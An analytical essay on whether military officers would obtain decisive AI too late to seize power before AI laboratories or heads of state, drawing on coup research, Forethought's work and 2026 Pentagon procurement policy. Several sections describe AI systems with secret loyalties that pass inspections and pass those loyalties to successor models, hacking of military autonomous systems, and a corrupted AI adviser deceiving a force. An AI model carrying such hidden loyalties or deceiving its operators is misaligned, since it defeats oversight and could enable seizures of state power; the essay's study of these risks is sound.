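# Would Armed Forces Get Decisive AI Too Late to Seize Power First?

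## What a military-first seizure would mean and how AI reaches armed forces

A coup d'état is an illegal seizure of state power by a small group, classically army officers. Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) now worry about AI-enabled coups, in which AI replaces people whose cooperation the plotters would once have needed, or gives the plotters abilities that their opponents lack. The possible plotters they usually consider are political leaders, military officers and the heads of frontier laboratories, the companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general AI models.

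One argument for ranking the officers low on that list is that laboratories, political leaders and intelligence services would have a decisive capability well before any combat unit did. A decisive capability here means AI good enough at tasks such as cyber operations, strategy or weapons design for its holder to overcome resistance.

Whether the timing argument is right affects which precautions a society takes. Outside audits of a company's models and a record of what its leaders do with them help guard against a seizure by its chief executive. Courts and legislators who can see how the government uses AI help guard against one by a president. Guarding against officers requires rules for who may command military AI, splitting that command among several people, and buying the systems from more than one supplier. A government that trusted the timing argument could leave the military rules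 for later, and if the argument were wrong, it would discover that it needed them only after fielding the systems.

### Officers, presidents and companies

In a military coup, senior officers order units to take control of the main institutions, announce that power has changed hands and see whether anyone resists. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the Oxford group Forethought, gave this description in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. In an executive coup, also called a self-coup or *autogolpe*, someone who already leads the government removes the checks on their power, often so gradually that nobody can say exactly when it happened. Davidson's example, in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, was Venezuela, which had been a fairly healthy democracy for 40 years before Hugo Chávez came to power.

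A seizure by a company would be stranger, because its leaders hold no office and command no troops. They would have to build a force of their own or gain hidden control of the state's. As parallels for building a private force, Davidson cited the English longbow at Agincourt and the industrial technology behind the British Empire, both cases of one country overpowering another. He said the new part of the claim is that this could happen quickly inside a single country.

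In a military-first seizure, serving officers take state power for themselves before any company or political leader has used AI to do so. This definition excludes seizures in which soldiers or military robots serve someone else. A general who sends troops into parliament on the president's orders is taking part in an executive coup, and a robot army that secretly obeys a company's chief executive would hand the state to that company, even if the robots officially belonged to the military.

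Real cases don't divide neatly into military and civilian seizures, because presidents need soldiers too. In December 2024 the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law, and soldiers tried to enter the National Assembly. Scholars agree, according to the German research institute GIGA, that a self-coup succeeds only with at least tacit support from the security forces. Yoon had loyalists in important commands but still failed, because opposition parties and citizens mobilised quickly. His failure was unusual. John Chin and Joe Wright reported in Asia Times that more than four in five self-coups by elected leaders succeed, compared with half of traditional coups. Some of that gap may be a selection effect, since a leader already in office can wait for good odds.

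### The historical record

The standard count of coups comes from Powell and Thyne's *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011). They define a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites within the state to unseat the sitting executive, and call it successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. By this definition, they found 457 attempts in 94 states, of which 227 succeeded. Africa and the Americas account for about two thirds of the attempts. Europe had 12, or 2.6%, and only a third of those succeeded.

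This base rate is evidence about military seizures of power, but it provides almost none about seizures by a country's leader or a company's executives. Powell and Thyne excluded 52 cases in which the leader was seizing extra power, and company executives could not appear in the data because they are outside the state. A broader register, the Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, runs from 1945 to early 2026 and lists 472 realised coups, 408 attempts and 281 conspiracies. Powell and Thyne excluded mere plots, partly because governments have reason to invent them.

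Very few of these events happened in mature democracies. Naunihal Singh, a political scientist at the US Naval War College, said in Democracy Paradox's *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022) that coups cluster in regimes between firm democracy and firm autocracy, in poorer countries, and in countries that have had coups before. He said nobody knows why. Long-standing democracies may have a legitimacy that soldiers respect, or they may have institutions competent enough to catch a plot early. He considered a coup in Canada extremely unlikely but not impossible.

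The uncertainty about what protects democracies from coups matters once armed forces use AI. If legitimacy protects them, it does so through what soldiers believe, so a force with fewer soldiers offers less of that protection. If competent institutions protect them, much depends on whether the people watching for plots have AI as good as the plotters'.

### A contest over expectations

In *Seizing power*, Singh draws on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and a dataset of 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000 to explain why some coups succeed. His total is higher than Powell and Thyne's even though it covers a shorter period, which suggests how much the count depends on the definition of a coup. Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what that person expects the others to choose. Earlier writers had treated it as a small battle, won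 by the stronger or more skilful side, or as a kind of election among officers, won by the more popular side.

An officer who hears that a coup has begun does not want to end up on the losing side or start a civil war. Both are reasons to join whichever side the other officers seem about to join. There are therefore two stable outcomes, each sustained by a self-fulfilling expectation. If everyone expects the army to stand by the government, anyone who moves against it expects to be arrested. If everyone believes that the plotters have already won, resisting looks both dangerous and pointless. Officers may dislike the outcome they settle into, and many told Singh that their own politics had little to do with the side they took.

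This is how a minority can win. Davidson conceded on the AXRP podcast that a third of an army cannot beat the other two thirds if those two thirds know they are united. But a tenth might succeed if the rest are unsure of one another and nobody wants to be the first to object. A stronger side can also lose this way. In Moscow in 1991, the plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters, but they called off the attack on parliament after becoming almost certain that their troops would not obey.

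The historian Danny Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, accepts Singh's general theory but disputes parts of it. Seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana, and his data begin in 1950, so they leave out the European and Japanese coups of the interwar years. Singh plays down ideology, but when young officers seized central Tokyo in February 1936, the emperor's open opposition defeated them because soldiers regarded him as divine. In Turkey in 2016, the plotters got their announcement on television, but the president answered through an aide's phone.

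Orbach's cases fit Singh's theory better than Orbach acknowledges. The emperor's word was decisive because every officer knew that every other officer would obey it. A constitution can play the same role in a democracy, and Davidson thinks it does in the United States, where soldiers are loyal to it and strongly expect their colleagues to be. This is a strong barrier, but it depends entirely on people's beliefs about other people.

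### Where AI enters

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is the most developed account of how AI could get around that barrier. It assumes AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence, and identifies three risk factors.

- **Singular loyalty.** AI systems that do the work of soldiers or officials could openly obey one leader. Even dictators have always needed other people, and those people could refuse.
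- **Secret loyalties.** A system could appear to serve its institution while working for someone else, most plausibly an executive at the laboratory that built it, and could pass the hidden loyalty on to later systems that it helps to build.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people could have the use of AI much stronger than anyone else's. If everybody had it, rivals could keep each other in check.

Singular and secret loyalties are most dangerous once institutions use AI on a large scale, but exclusive access is dangerous even without large-scale use.

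The paper then describes four routes to a coup through military AI. With a *flawed command structure*, the armed forces adopt autonomous systems that put the orders of a head of state or a senior officer above the law, and that person uses them to seize power. With *secret loyalties*, the systems pass every inspection but later obey somebody outside the chain of command. With *hacking*, a group with far better cyber capabilities than anyone else disables some of the military's autonomous systems and takes over others. With a *secret build-up of force*, AI designs and manufactures weapons without the human workers who might have raised the alarm. This last route might be attempted by a company executive, a head of state, or an officer who abuses military purchasing.

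Of the four routes, only the secret build-up can happen before the state's own forces have deployed autonomous systems. On the other three, a president or chief executive also has to wait for the military to deploy them. This complicates the timing argument, because slow military adoption would hold back everyone who might seize power by those routes, not only the officers.

A military-first seizure would not require full automation. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other units from intervening, and Davidson has suggested that it might be enough if a tenth of the military's AI systems were secretly loyal and the rest did nothing in a crisis. Forethought also describes a coup without robots, in which a few officers with access to the best cyber tools corrupt an AI adviser that most of the force relies on, so that it tells everyone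 the army already backs the coup. This would be a software version of the coordination game Singh describes. It requires AI in headquarters, which is a much easier condition to meet than AI in weapons.

### From the laboratory to a unit

How late officers would get a decisive model depends on how it reaches them. The United States is the natural example because it has most of the frontier laboratories and its defence department publishes a fair amount about what it buys.

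A laboratory's own staff use a new model before anyone else. The time a laboratory uses a model before releasing it is its *internal lead*. In 2025 Forethought estimated that this lead lasts months, and pointed out that employees could work with versions that had few of the public version's safety restrictions.

The next stage is public release. A lieutenant can use the model on a phone that day, but only as a private citizen, under the public restrictions and without military data. If the model is open-weight, meaning the developer has published its trained parameters, an armed force can also install it without asking the developer's permission. In either case, the model is not yet on a military network.

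To run on a government network, software needs an *authority to operate*, a formal decision by a responsible official that the security risk is acceptable. Getting one takes work even for a famous product. Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, reported that the Pentagon approved an OpenAI product for unclassified use in August 2026 after months of security testing.

AI usually reaches armed forces first through the unclassified network, where people do their office work. The Pentagon's portal there, GenAI.mil, offered Google's Gemini before officials announced on 31 August 2026 that they were adding ChatGPT and Grok (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The portal is open to 3 million people (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). Three weeks after that figure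 was published, Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, reported that about one in six of them used it heavily. These assistants help with everyday work and have no command role.

Secret and top-secret work happens on classified networks, which are government systems cleared for such data and separated from the public internet. A company cannot serve these networks from its ordinary data centres, so someone has to install each new version of a model on approved computers inside them. Frontier models already run on these networks, though the supply can change abruptly. In September 2026, the US Department of Defense was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October and was making early deployments of frontier models tuned for military use (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

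A model on a secret network can summarise intelligence or draft a plan. To do more, it has to connect to command software, the programs staffs use to track forces, choose targets and pass orders. It then needs live data and permission to act, and staff need training to work with it. Control of weapons comes last and takes the most work. A drone that loses its radio link, for example, needs a model small enough to run on board, and manufacturers have to build the drones. This last stage is the one that involves field forces, the units that hold and use weapons, as distinct from headquarters, research offices and intelligence agencies. As of 2025, according to Forethought, military AI was designed to follow instructions, and human operators were responsible for keeping within the law.

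The *access lag* is the time between a model's public release and its availability on a military network. The *fielding lag* is the further time until operational units can act with it, through integrated software, trained users and autonomous hardware. For a given model, the distance between the laboratory's first use and a unit's first use is a simple sum:

total delay = internal lead + access lag + fielding lag

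Suppose, for illustration, that a laboratory uses a model for four months before release, approval and installation take six more, and integration into a military unit takes two years. The unit can then use the model in operations 34 months after the laboratory could first use it, and by then the laboratory has moved on to much newer models.

However, none of the three terms is a single number. A model may reach the unclassified network long before the top-secret one. If a government obtains a model before the public does, the access lag is negative and shortens the laboratory's lead. The fielding lag depends on what the holder wants to do. An infantry brigade may wait years for autonomous vehicles, while a cyber headquarters, whose weapons are already software, could have almost no lag.

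## The case that laboratories or political leaders would move first

Nobody appears to have published the whole timing argument. Its parts come from separate work on AI-enabled coups and on military procurement, and some of the researchers who supplied them would not accept the conclusion. In its strongest form, the argument has five premises.

1. Laboratories use their models for months before releasing them.
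2. Laboratories will hold back the most dangerous abilities, such as hacking and weapons design, for longest.
3. Company executives and heads of state can demand early access to whatever a laboratory is holding back.
4. Field forces come last, because a unit needs integrated software, trained users and new hardware before it can act with a model.
5. Whoever has a decisive capability early can seize power, harden the state's defences or change the rules on who commands military AI, and can do so before officers are able to act.

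If all five hold, officers would be too late, because somebody else would have taken power or made it much harder to take by the time their units could use a decisive capability. This would be true even if the early actor were a law-abiding government that used its head start to secure its networks.

### Who gets access early

The first three premises come mostly from Forethought. Its researchers thought laboratories' internal lead of some months would matter more once AI began speeding up AI research, because a slightly newer model could then be far more capable. They also expected release delays to grow as laboratories worried more about safety and security. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that if laboratories released models six or twelve months late during a period of rapid self-improvement, the public could be very far behind them.

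Forethought expected laboratories to withhold superhuman skill in military research, strategy, persuasion and cyber offence from the public for a long time, and perhaps from many of their own staff. Today many researchers need the newest models to do their jobs. If AI replaced those researchers, only a few senior people might still have access, and they could hide how good the models were, so outsiders would not know they had fallen behind.

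Holding back a model can also help defenders. Under Anthropic's Glasswing programme, outside partners could use a model with strong hacking abilities to strengthen their own systems before a wider release. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *How should we update on AI enabled coups post Mythos* argued that this makes some coups harder, because they depend on defenders being slower than attackers. This is the best support for the fifth premise's claim about hardening defences. Forethought similarly recommended giving the strongest cyber tools first to the people who secure critical systems. But it included the armed forces in that group, so a government that followed this advice would give some officers the tools early.

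The third premise has a similar problem. Forethought argued that chief executives could demand unrestricted and unmonitored access by saying it made them more productive or reduced legal risk, and that employees would struggle to stop them. It thought heads of state and military leaders could do the same by appealing to national security. It also counted military officials among the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup. Anyone who uses its work to rank officers low must also argue either that a president would refuse the generals access, or that generals with access would still lack units able to act on it.

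### Companies compared with presidents

In his AXRP interview, Davidson compared the different advantages of laboratories and political leaders. He said laboratories are ahead on exclusive access because they are "just going to have it by default", whereas a head of state would have to intervene heavily in how AI is developed.

The companies' difficulty comes later, when they need AI that is loyal to them to spread through the government and the armed forces. Nobody would knowingly install such systems, so the loyalty has to stay hidden, and Davidson thought a company would find it hard to be sure that it would. Five years after training, somebody might expose it by running a new kind of test on a stored copy of the model. Employees might have better tools for inspecting models than the plotters expected, and records of the training data might survive. He imagined an executive's AI advisers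 reporting, for most of the period of rapid progress, that the plan would probably be discovered.

Even a perfectly hidden loyalty in a company's general model might not carry over to weapons. Davidson expected hundreds of specialised AI systems, rather than the general model, to run hundreds of kinds of military equipment. The company's model would have to help design those systems so that its owner could later control them all. Contractors would review the designs, and armed forces that already worry about Chinese spies inside the laboratories would look for tampering. He called this a significant technical hurdle that might prove impossible to overcome.

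A president could take control of military AI openly. In Davidson's example, tension with China is rising and the United States is rushing AI into its forces. The president says that military AI should obey the commander-in-chief, as drones always have. Opponents point out that this would make a coup possible, but the president defeats them with ordinary political power. The president's advantage comes from authority over which AI the armed forces install and whom it obeys, not from having better AI than anyone else.

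Davidson was much less sure that a head of state could succeed with exclusive access alone. He thought the obvious way to use that access would be to ask for advice on getting loyal systems installed. Without such systems, the leader would have to build up force in secret, which Davidson thought could work if the more science-fiction-like claims about AI proved right.

Davidson said there were considerations on both sides and did not choose between them. Asked how likely an AI-enabled coup in the United States was, he guessed 10% and called the number "very made up". He based it on the laboratory and executive routes and added nothing for a coup by military officers. This does not support the timing argument, because the reason he had given earlier in the interview was historical. Mature democracies, he said, have resisted military coups well but have lately looked weaker against elected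 leaders who remove the checks on their power. When the host suggested that an admiral might win over a robot force, Davidson agreed that people in the military could do something like this. He thought the likelier ones would be those who buy the systems and set up their software, and they work far from the field forces that the fourth premise is about.

### Why field forces would be slow

Steckler (2026), a former US Army aviation officer, gives the fullest recent account of military delay in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*. He used autonomous drones as a test case and sorted the obstacles into eight groups: technical problems, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industrial capacity, testing, integration and oversight. He used the Army's fitness test to show how slowly even small changes can go. The Army began developing a new test in 2013, tried it out in 2017,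 made it official in 2022, and replaced it in June 2025.

Some of the delay comes from the security testing that software must pass to receive an authority to operate, before any unit gets it. Funding also moves slowly. When the Pentagon put its AI office under its research and development branch, the Council on Foreign Relations article *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* warned that AI projects would have to go through the department's normal administrative and budget process. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has called the buying of new weapons technology "unacceptably slow", according to the Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI*.

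Armed forces are also short of usable data. In 2024 the manager of Project Linchpin, an Army programme that supplies AI to other programmes, said the service's data was in "pretty tough shape", scattered and unlabelled. Steckler reported that the Navy was capturing only a tiny share of the data its warships produce. By comparison, the self-driving car company Waymo has more than 500,000 hours of recorded driving from the places where its cars operate, and its cars still sometimes need help from remote operators. On the small computers that drones can carry, the best object-detection models perform roughly 30% worse than their laboratory versions.

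Caution about autonomy could also slow the armed forces down. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who led the Pentagon team behind the first US policy on autonomous weapons, told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025 that senior American officers want humans to stay in the loop, although official policy does not require it. Armed forces tend to be conservative about new ways of fighting, partly because they can't find out what works until they fight a war. Davidson suggested to 80,000 Hours that a military might also adopt AI slowly because it feared coups. But he warned that a company with a large industrial base might then overtake the armed forces by switching its factories to weapons.

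Scharre disputes the common view that the United States and China are in an AI arms race, noting that AI takes up only about 1% of the US defence budget. He describes an "adoption competition", in which the winner is the country whose armed forces learn to use the technology well. He argues that working out what to do with a tank or an aeroplane mattered more than getting one first. His view agrees with the academic work that Steckler builds on. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, holds that the speed of adoption depends on organisational change as well as money. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, holds that states gain a military advantage by spreading a technology widely, not only by inventing it.

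Scharre's view strengthens the fourth premise but weakens the fifth. If a model is of little use until an organisation has learned to use it, then it is also of little use to a laboratory with no soldiers or a president whose staff have hardly tried it. Getting a model early then helps only those who spend the extra time learning to use it. Davidson similarly told 80,000 Hours that plotters might gain an advantage simply by relying heavily on their AI while politicians ignored theirs.

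Studies of how long a whole force takes to change may overstate how long its quickest part would need. An article in the defence journal War on the Rocks argued that competition between militaries depends on how broadly they integrate a capability, and warned that without more staff and infrastructure, adoption would stay in "a handful of early-adopter offices". That would be a failure for a country preparing for war, but it might not be for a coup plotter, who may need only a few battalions.

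The delay also depends on the technology and on whether there is a major war. Steckler found that software is easier to build and spread than drones, and that a total war against an equal opponent would lower most of the barriers, though factories and integration would still take time. Scharre expected cyberwarfare to adopt AI fastest because it already takes place inside computers. The fourth premise is therefore strongest for drone units in peacetime and weakest for cyber units or any force in a major war.

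### Fast AI and slow armies

Before the current push to adopt AI, many people predicted that armed forces would be slow to do so. In 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the think tank where Scharre is a vice president, wrote that the conventional wisdom since the Cold War has portrayed government as a clumsy bureaucracy that will always trail industry, but argued that government may sometimes be an early adopter. Scharre himself expected the move to swarms of cooperating drones, and to combat too fast for people to follow, to take several decades.

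Forecasts of AI progress have had much shorter timescales. In *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of the near future, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) considered it quite plausible that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would arrive by the end of the decade. If both forecasts were right, a laboratory would have decisive AI many years before armies had reorganised around it, and the timing argument would look very strong.

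These claims are hard to reconcile, though. AI that capable would also speed up designing and integrating weapons. Forethought expected millions of AI researchers to advance military technology so quickly that armed forces would face intense pressure to deploy it. War, or the fear of it, would make them less careful. Scharre's estimate of decades seems to assume a more ordinary rate of progress, so anyone who expects superintelligence soon has a reason to shorten it.

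A scenario is also weak evidence for any particular date. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail. He acknowledged that specific statements are less likely to turn out true than vague ones, but said they are useful for thinking a situation through even when each is unlikely.

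### How long the early actor would have

Two cases with illustrative numbers show how much depends on the length of the delays. In both, a laboratory starts using a decisive model three months before releasing it.

| | Slow adoption | Fast adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Internal lead | 3 months | 3 months |
| Access lag | 6 months | 1 month |
| Fielding lag | 18 months | 6 months |
| Laboratory's head start over field units | 27 months | 10 months |

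These totals apply to the laboratory. A president who first got the model on the day of its public release would have 24 months in the slow case and 7 in the fast one. A president who demanded access a month after the laboratory began using the model would have 26 months in the slow case and 9 in the fast one.

Preemption is possible only if the early actor needs less time than the head start provides:

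time the early actor needs < head start over field units

A company that needed a year to turn its model into control of the state could finish 15 months before officers were able to act if the armed forces adopted AI slowly. If they adopted it quickly, officers could act two months before the company was ready. Even an actor with enough time would have to decide to use it, and most executives and presidents may never do so. This leaves open how much anyone could achieve in such a period, though the three options in the fifth premise would clearly take different amounts of time.

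Changing the rules could be the quickest, since a head of state may be able to decide by order whom a new military system obeys. Hardening defences takes as long as finding and repairing the weaknesses in the systems that matter. Seizing power by legal means could be very slow. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that changing the US Constitution needs large majorities in Congress and among the states, and that senators face election only every six years. Even 27 months would probably be too short. He thought a leader in a hurry might create a rival legislature, as happened in Venezuela, or push through careless automation of the armed forces and then use them.

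The simple sum leaves out a delay in the last of these options, because anyone who plans to use the military's own robots has to wait for them too. In the slow case, the early actor faces the same 18-month fielding lag as the officers and cannot strike first by this route. The early actor does gain time to decide whom the robots will obey when they arrive. Davidson thought a laboratory might plant secret loyalties in its models years before the armed forces automated. Slow adoption would give such a plotter more time to prepare, but also give auditors more time to discover the plot.

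The two cases differ by 17 months, and the fielding lag accounts for 12 of them. Officers who could act through software alone would avoid most of that lag. If a cyber headquarters could use the model as soon as it reached the military network, it would be nine months behind the laboratory in the slow case and four in the fast one.

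## The case that armed forces can keep up

In the fast-adoption example, a new model reaches a military network one month after its public release. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, adopted nearly the same goal in January 2026. Its leaders think the military is slow because earlier officials chose to add approvals and committees, not because armed forces are inherently slow, and that today's officials can remove them. If they are right, the access lag could shrink to weeks, and part of the fielding lag might disappear too.

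Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this case at the rocket company SpaceX on 12 January. According to the Department of War's transcript, *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*, he complained of "staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years" and of councils that "coordinated but never decided". He said officials would now treat obstacles in security approval, testing and contracting as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". He promised the leading models on every classified and unclassified network "very soon" and called this "long overdue". According to *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, has likewise stressed that the department historically deployed too little AI.

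Commercial firms have already built the models, so the department only has to permit their installation, supply data and pay for them. On this view, the rules that slow those steps are largely the department's own, so its leaders can waive them. Of the eight groups of obstacles that Steckler listed, this argument applies best to bureaucracy and may apply to parts of testing and oversight. It does not apply to industrial capacity, because building a drone factory takes more than waiving rules.

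### The 30-day rule

In a memorandum he signed on 9 January, Hegseth wrote that the Department of War could not work with models that were "months or years old" (Department of War, 2026). He told its Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) to agree a schedule with vendors that would let the department install each new model "within 30 days of public release". He made this "a primary procurement criterion" for future model purchases.

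Hegseth ordered an arrangement that would make it possible for the latest models to reach warfighters within 30 days, but he did not require any particular unit to install a model by then. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* overstated the rule by presenting it as a mandate to deliver the models within that time. The rule is a primary criterion for future purchases, and Hegseth gave the same rank to "model objectivity", by which he meant answers free of what he called ideological tuning.

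Even so, vendors have good reason to take a procurement criterion seriously. The law firm Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) warned contractors that the choice of supplier might come to depend on how often a company updates its models and whether it will support any lawful military use. A company whose government version trailed its public one by a year could then lose sales to a quicker rival. Such gaps have been common enough. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) reported that Microsoft took 18 months to offer GPT-4 in its top-secret government cloud, and called the new rule a "sharp break" with that period.

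### Approvals, data and monthly reports

Thirty days is not long for a security approval, so Hegseth asked for "rapid ATO reciprocity". This means that one office accepts an authority to operate (ATO) that another has already granted, instead of repeating the tests. It speeds up every approval after the first. Hegseth also ordered a monthly Barrier Removal Board with "authority to waive non-statutory requirements", which covers the department's own rules but not acts of Congress.

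Once installed, a model needs military data, and the offices that hold the data may not want to share it. The CDAO can now "direct release of any DoW data to cleared users with valid purpose", within security guidelines. An office that refuses has seven days to justify the refusal to the under secretary for research and engineering, who can resolve the matter or pass it to the deputy secretary. Hegseth said in his speech that the deputy secretary could dismiss staff or withhold money if the obstruction continued. This power should speed up integration, but it also makes it harder for officials to refuse improper requests for data.

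Hegseth set up seven "pace-setting projects", each under a single leader who must show progress every month to the deputy secretary and the under secretary. The CDAO must measure how quickly each project deploys its systems. One project, Swarm Forge, brings elite combat units together with technology firms to try out new ways of fighting. Another, Agent Network, develops AI agents for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. Commanders may have their resources reviewed if their exercises make no meaningful use of AI.

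These measures are meant to shorten the fielding lag. Hegseth set no general deadline for fielding like the 30-day one, but he required each project to hold a first demonstration with its intended users within six months. A demonstration falls far short of equipping an army, but it means a few elite units could have working systems well before the rest of the force.

### What changed after 2023

The Department of Defense's earlier *Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy* (2023), issued under Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks, also called for fast deployment, "measured in hours or days, not months or years". Hicks pursued this through persuasion and local initiative rather than the deadlines and central authority that Hegseth relied on.

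| | 2023 strategy | January 2026 memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| New models | Faster deployment as an aim, with no deadline for new models | Vendors must make deployment possible within 30 days of public release |
| Data | Owners in each field manage their own data | The CDAO can order its release, and owners have seven days to justify a refusal |
| Obstacles | Leaders build consensus around changes | A monthly board can waive rules that are not law |
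| Progress | Annual review of the strategy | Monthly reports on the seven main projects |
| Limits on use | "Responsible AI" at the top of a pyramid of needs, tied to the department's ethical principles | Contracts must allow "any lawful use" |

Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) reported that this was the third such strategy in four years, and that it shared much with the 2023 version but had far more specific plans for adoption. Analysts at Forecast International were unsure how much the seven projects would differ from the department's many earlier efforts to modernise.

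The data order gives some support to that doubt. Hegseth was enforcing rules from a May 2021 memorandum, so for more than four years an instruction from the top had not been enough. This time, anyone who refuses faces a deadline and must answer to a named official. Hegseth's own plans have also slipped. He said xAI's Grok would join the Pentagon's AI portal in January, but Vincent reported its arrival at the end of August.

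### Eight companies and a presidential order

On 1 May 2026 the Department of War announced agreements under which SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle will "deploy their advanced AI capabilities on the Department's classified networks for lawful operational use" (*The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies*). The agreements cover Impact Level 6, which is for secret data, and Impact Level 7, a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems.

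The list includes companies that train models and companies that supply chips and data centres, and a classified network needs both. Having several suppliers also protects the department if one of them is late or pulls out. Michael said on television that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner", as Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reported. The agreements removed a barrier to entry, but they didn't determine how long the lag would be. The department gave no dates for when the models would be available, and some of the companies were still settling the details.

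Anthropic was not on the list, although its Claude model was already in use on classified networks. The company wanted contract terms barring the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans or in lethal autonomous weapons. The department demanded freedom to use them for any lawful purpose, then declared the company a supply-chain risk and ordered staff to remove its products. Vincent reported that a federal judge ruled these actions illegal in late August. The dispute supports the claim that the access lag is a matter of policy, though not in the way Hegseth meant, because it shows that a government able to shorten the lag by order can also lengthen it by falling out with a leading laboratory.

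President Trump extended the push for speed to the intelligence agencies on 5 June 2026, when he signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Its policy is to "make the most advanced frontier models broadly available to national security professionals without delay". Section 4(a) gave the defence secretary, the director of national intelligence and the heads of agencies with intelligence branches 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to update how they buy AI. The new procedures must ensure "rapid onboarding of the most advanced AI models from multiple vendors", thereby "closing the capability gap between what is available to the public" and what the government's national-security staff can use. Trump set no deadline for closing the gap itself.

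Other parts of NSPM-11 address practical causes of delay. Officials had 90 days to plan access to computing power, including high-security data centres, and 120 days to create a training curriculum and begin exchanging data and models across separate secure networks. The memorandum still depends on funding from Congress, a requirement that neither a president nor a Barrier Removal Board can waive.

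Trump also told agencies to make sure that no company could disable a system the armed forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. This lowers the risk of a coup by making it harder for a company to slip a secret loyalty into a military system through an update. But it also raises the risk, because the company could not switch the system off if officers, or a president, began to misuse it.

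Supporters and critics agree that NSPM-11 favours speed. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) said the Biden administration's memorandum, which NSPM-11 replaced, had burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates". Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described a move from "cautious governance first to speed of adoption first". The privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismissed the order's assurances about constitutional rights and civil liberties as "lip service".

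### Why rivals might rush

A later administration could bring back the slower process. But Forethought's work on AI-enabled coups suggests there would be haste under any administration, because military competition pushes states to deploy AI before safeguards are ready.

Suppose two rival states are both developing military AI. Both would be safer if each tested its systems thoroughly, and settled who may command them, before putting them into service. But if one state waits and the other does not, the one that waited may lose a war or have to give way to threats. If the other state does wait, deploying first brings an advantage. Each government therefore has a reason to hurry whatever it expects its rival to do. Rapid AI progress makes this worse, because a few months of testing could then mean fighting with a much weaker system. A government will rush when it believes that

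expected loss from falling behind > expected loss from deploying an unready system

Hegseth put this inequality into words in his memorandum, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", alignment being the problem of getting AI to do what people intend. He did not estimate either risk. He also did not mention the danger that someone might turn badly governed military AI against the state, which would add to the right-hand side.

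Scharre told Rodriguez that competition could also override officers' preference for keeping people in the loop. He cited Bob Work, a former deputy defence secretary, who asked how the United States would respond if a rival's autonomous weapons made bad decisions but made them faster. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Pentagon's top AI officer invoked competition to oppose calls to slow AI development, saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach".

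Even if Scharre is right to doubt that the US and China are in an arms race, officials who believe they are in one will still hurry. A better objection is that armed forces have their own reasons to be careful, since commanders don't want weapons that fail in battle or obey the wrong person. NSPM-11 does include such safeguards. In it, Trump ordered an update within 90 days to Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, to ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". He also ordered standard methods for testing AI. But officials had the same 120-day deadline to submit those methods for review as to speed up purchasing, and nothing in the order makes the purchases wait for the tests.

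Outside checks on how governments use AI may be inadequate. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* argued that companies are badly placed to police what governments do with the companies' models, partly because contracts often forbid them to keep any data. Legislatures often lack the access and staff to do so. Automation also leaves fewer officials who could refuse or delay an unlawful order.

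If this argument is right, the fourth premise of the timing argument is weaker than peacetime experience suggests, because field forces would get autonomous systems sooner and under looser rules. A president who commands those forces would also benefit, so this faster adoption would narrow the gap between officers and companies more than the gap between officers and presidents.

### A clock that starts at public release

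Someone who accepts the timing argument can reply that the 30-day rule doesn't shorten the laboratory's internal lead, because the 30 days start at public release. In the slow-adoption example, cutting the access lag from six months to one would reduce the laboratory's head start over field units from 27 months to 22. The three months before release and the 18 months of fielding would remain.

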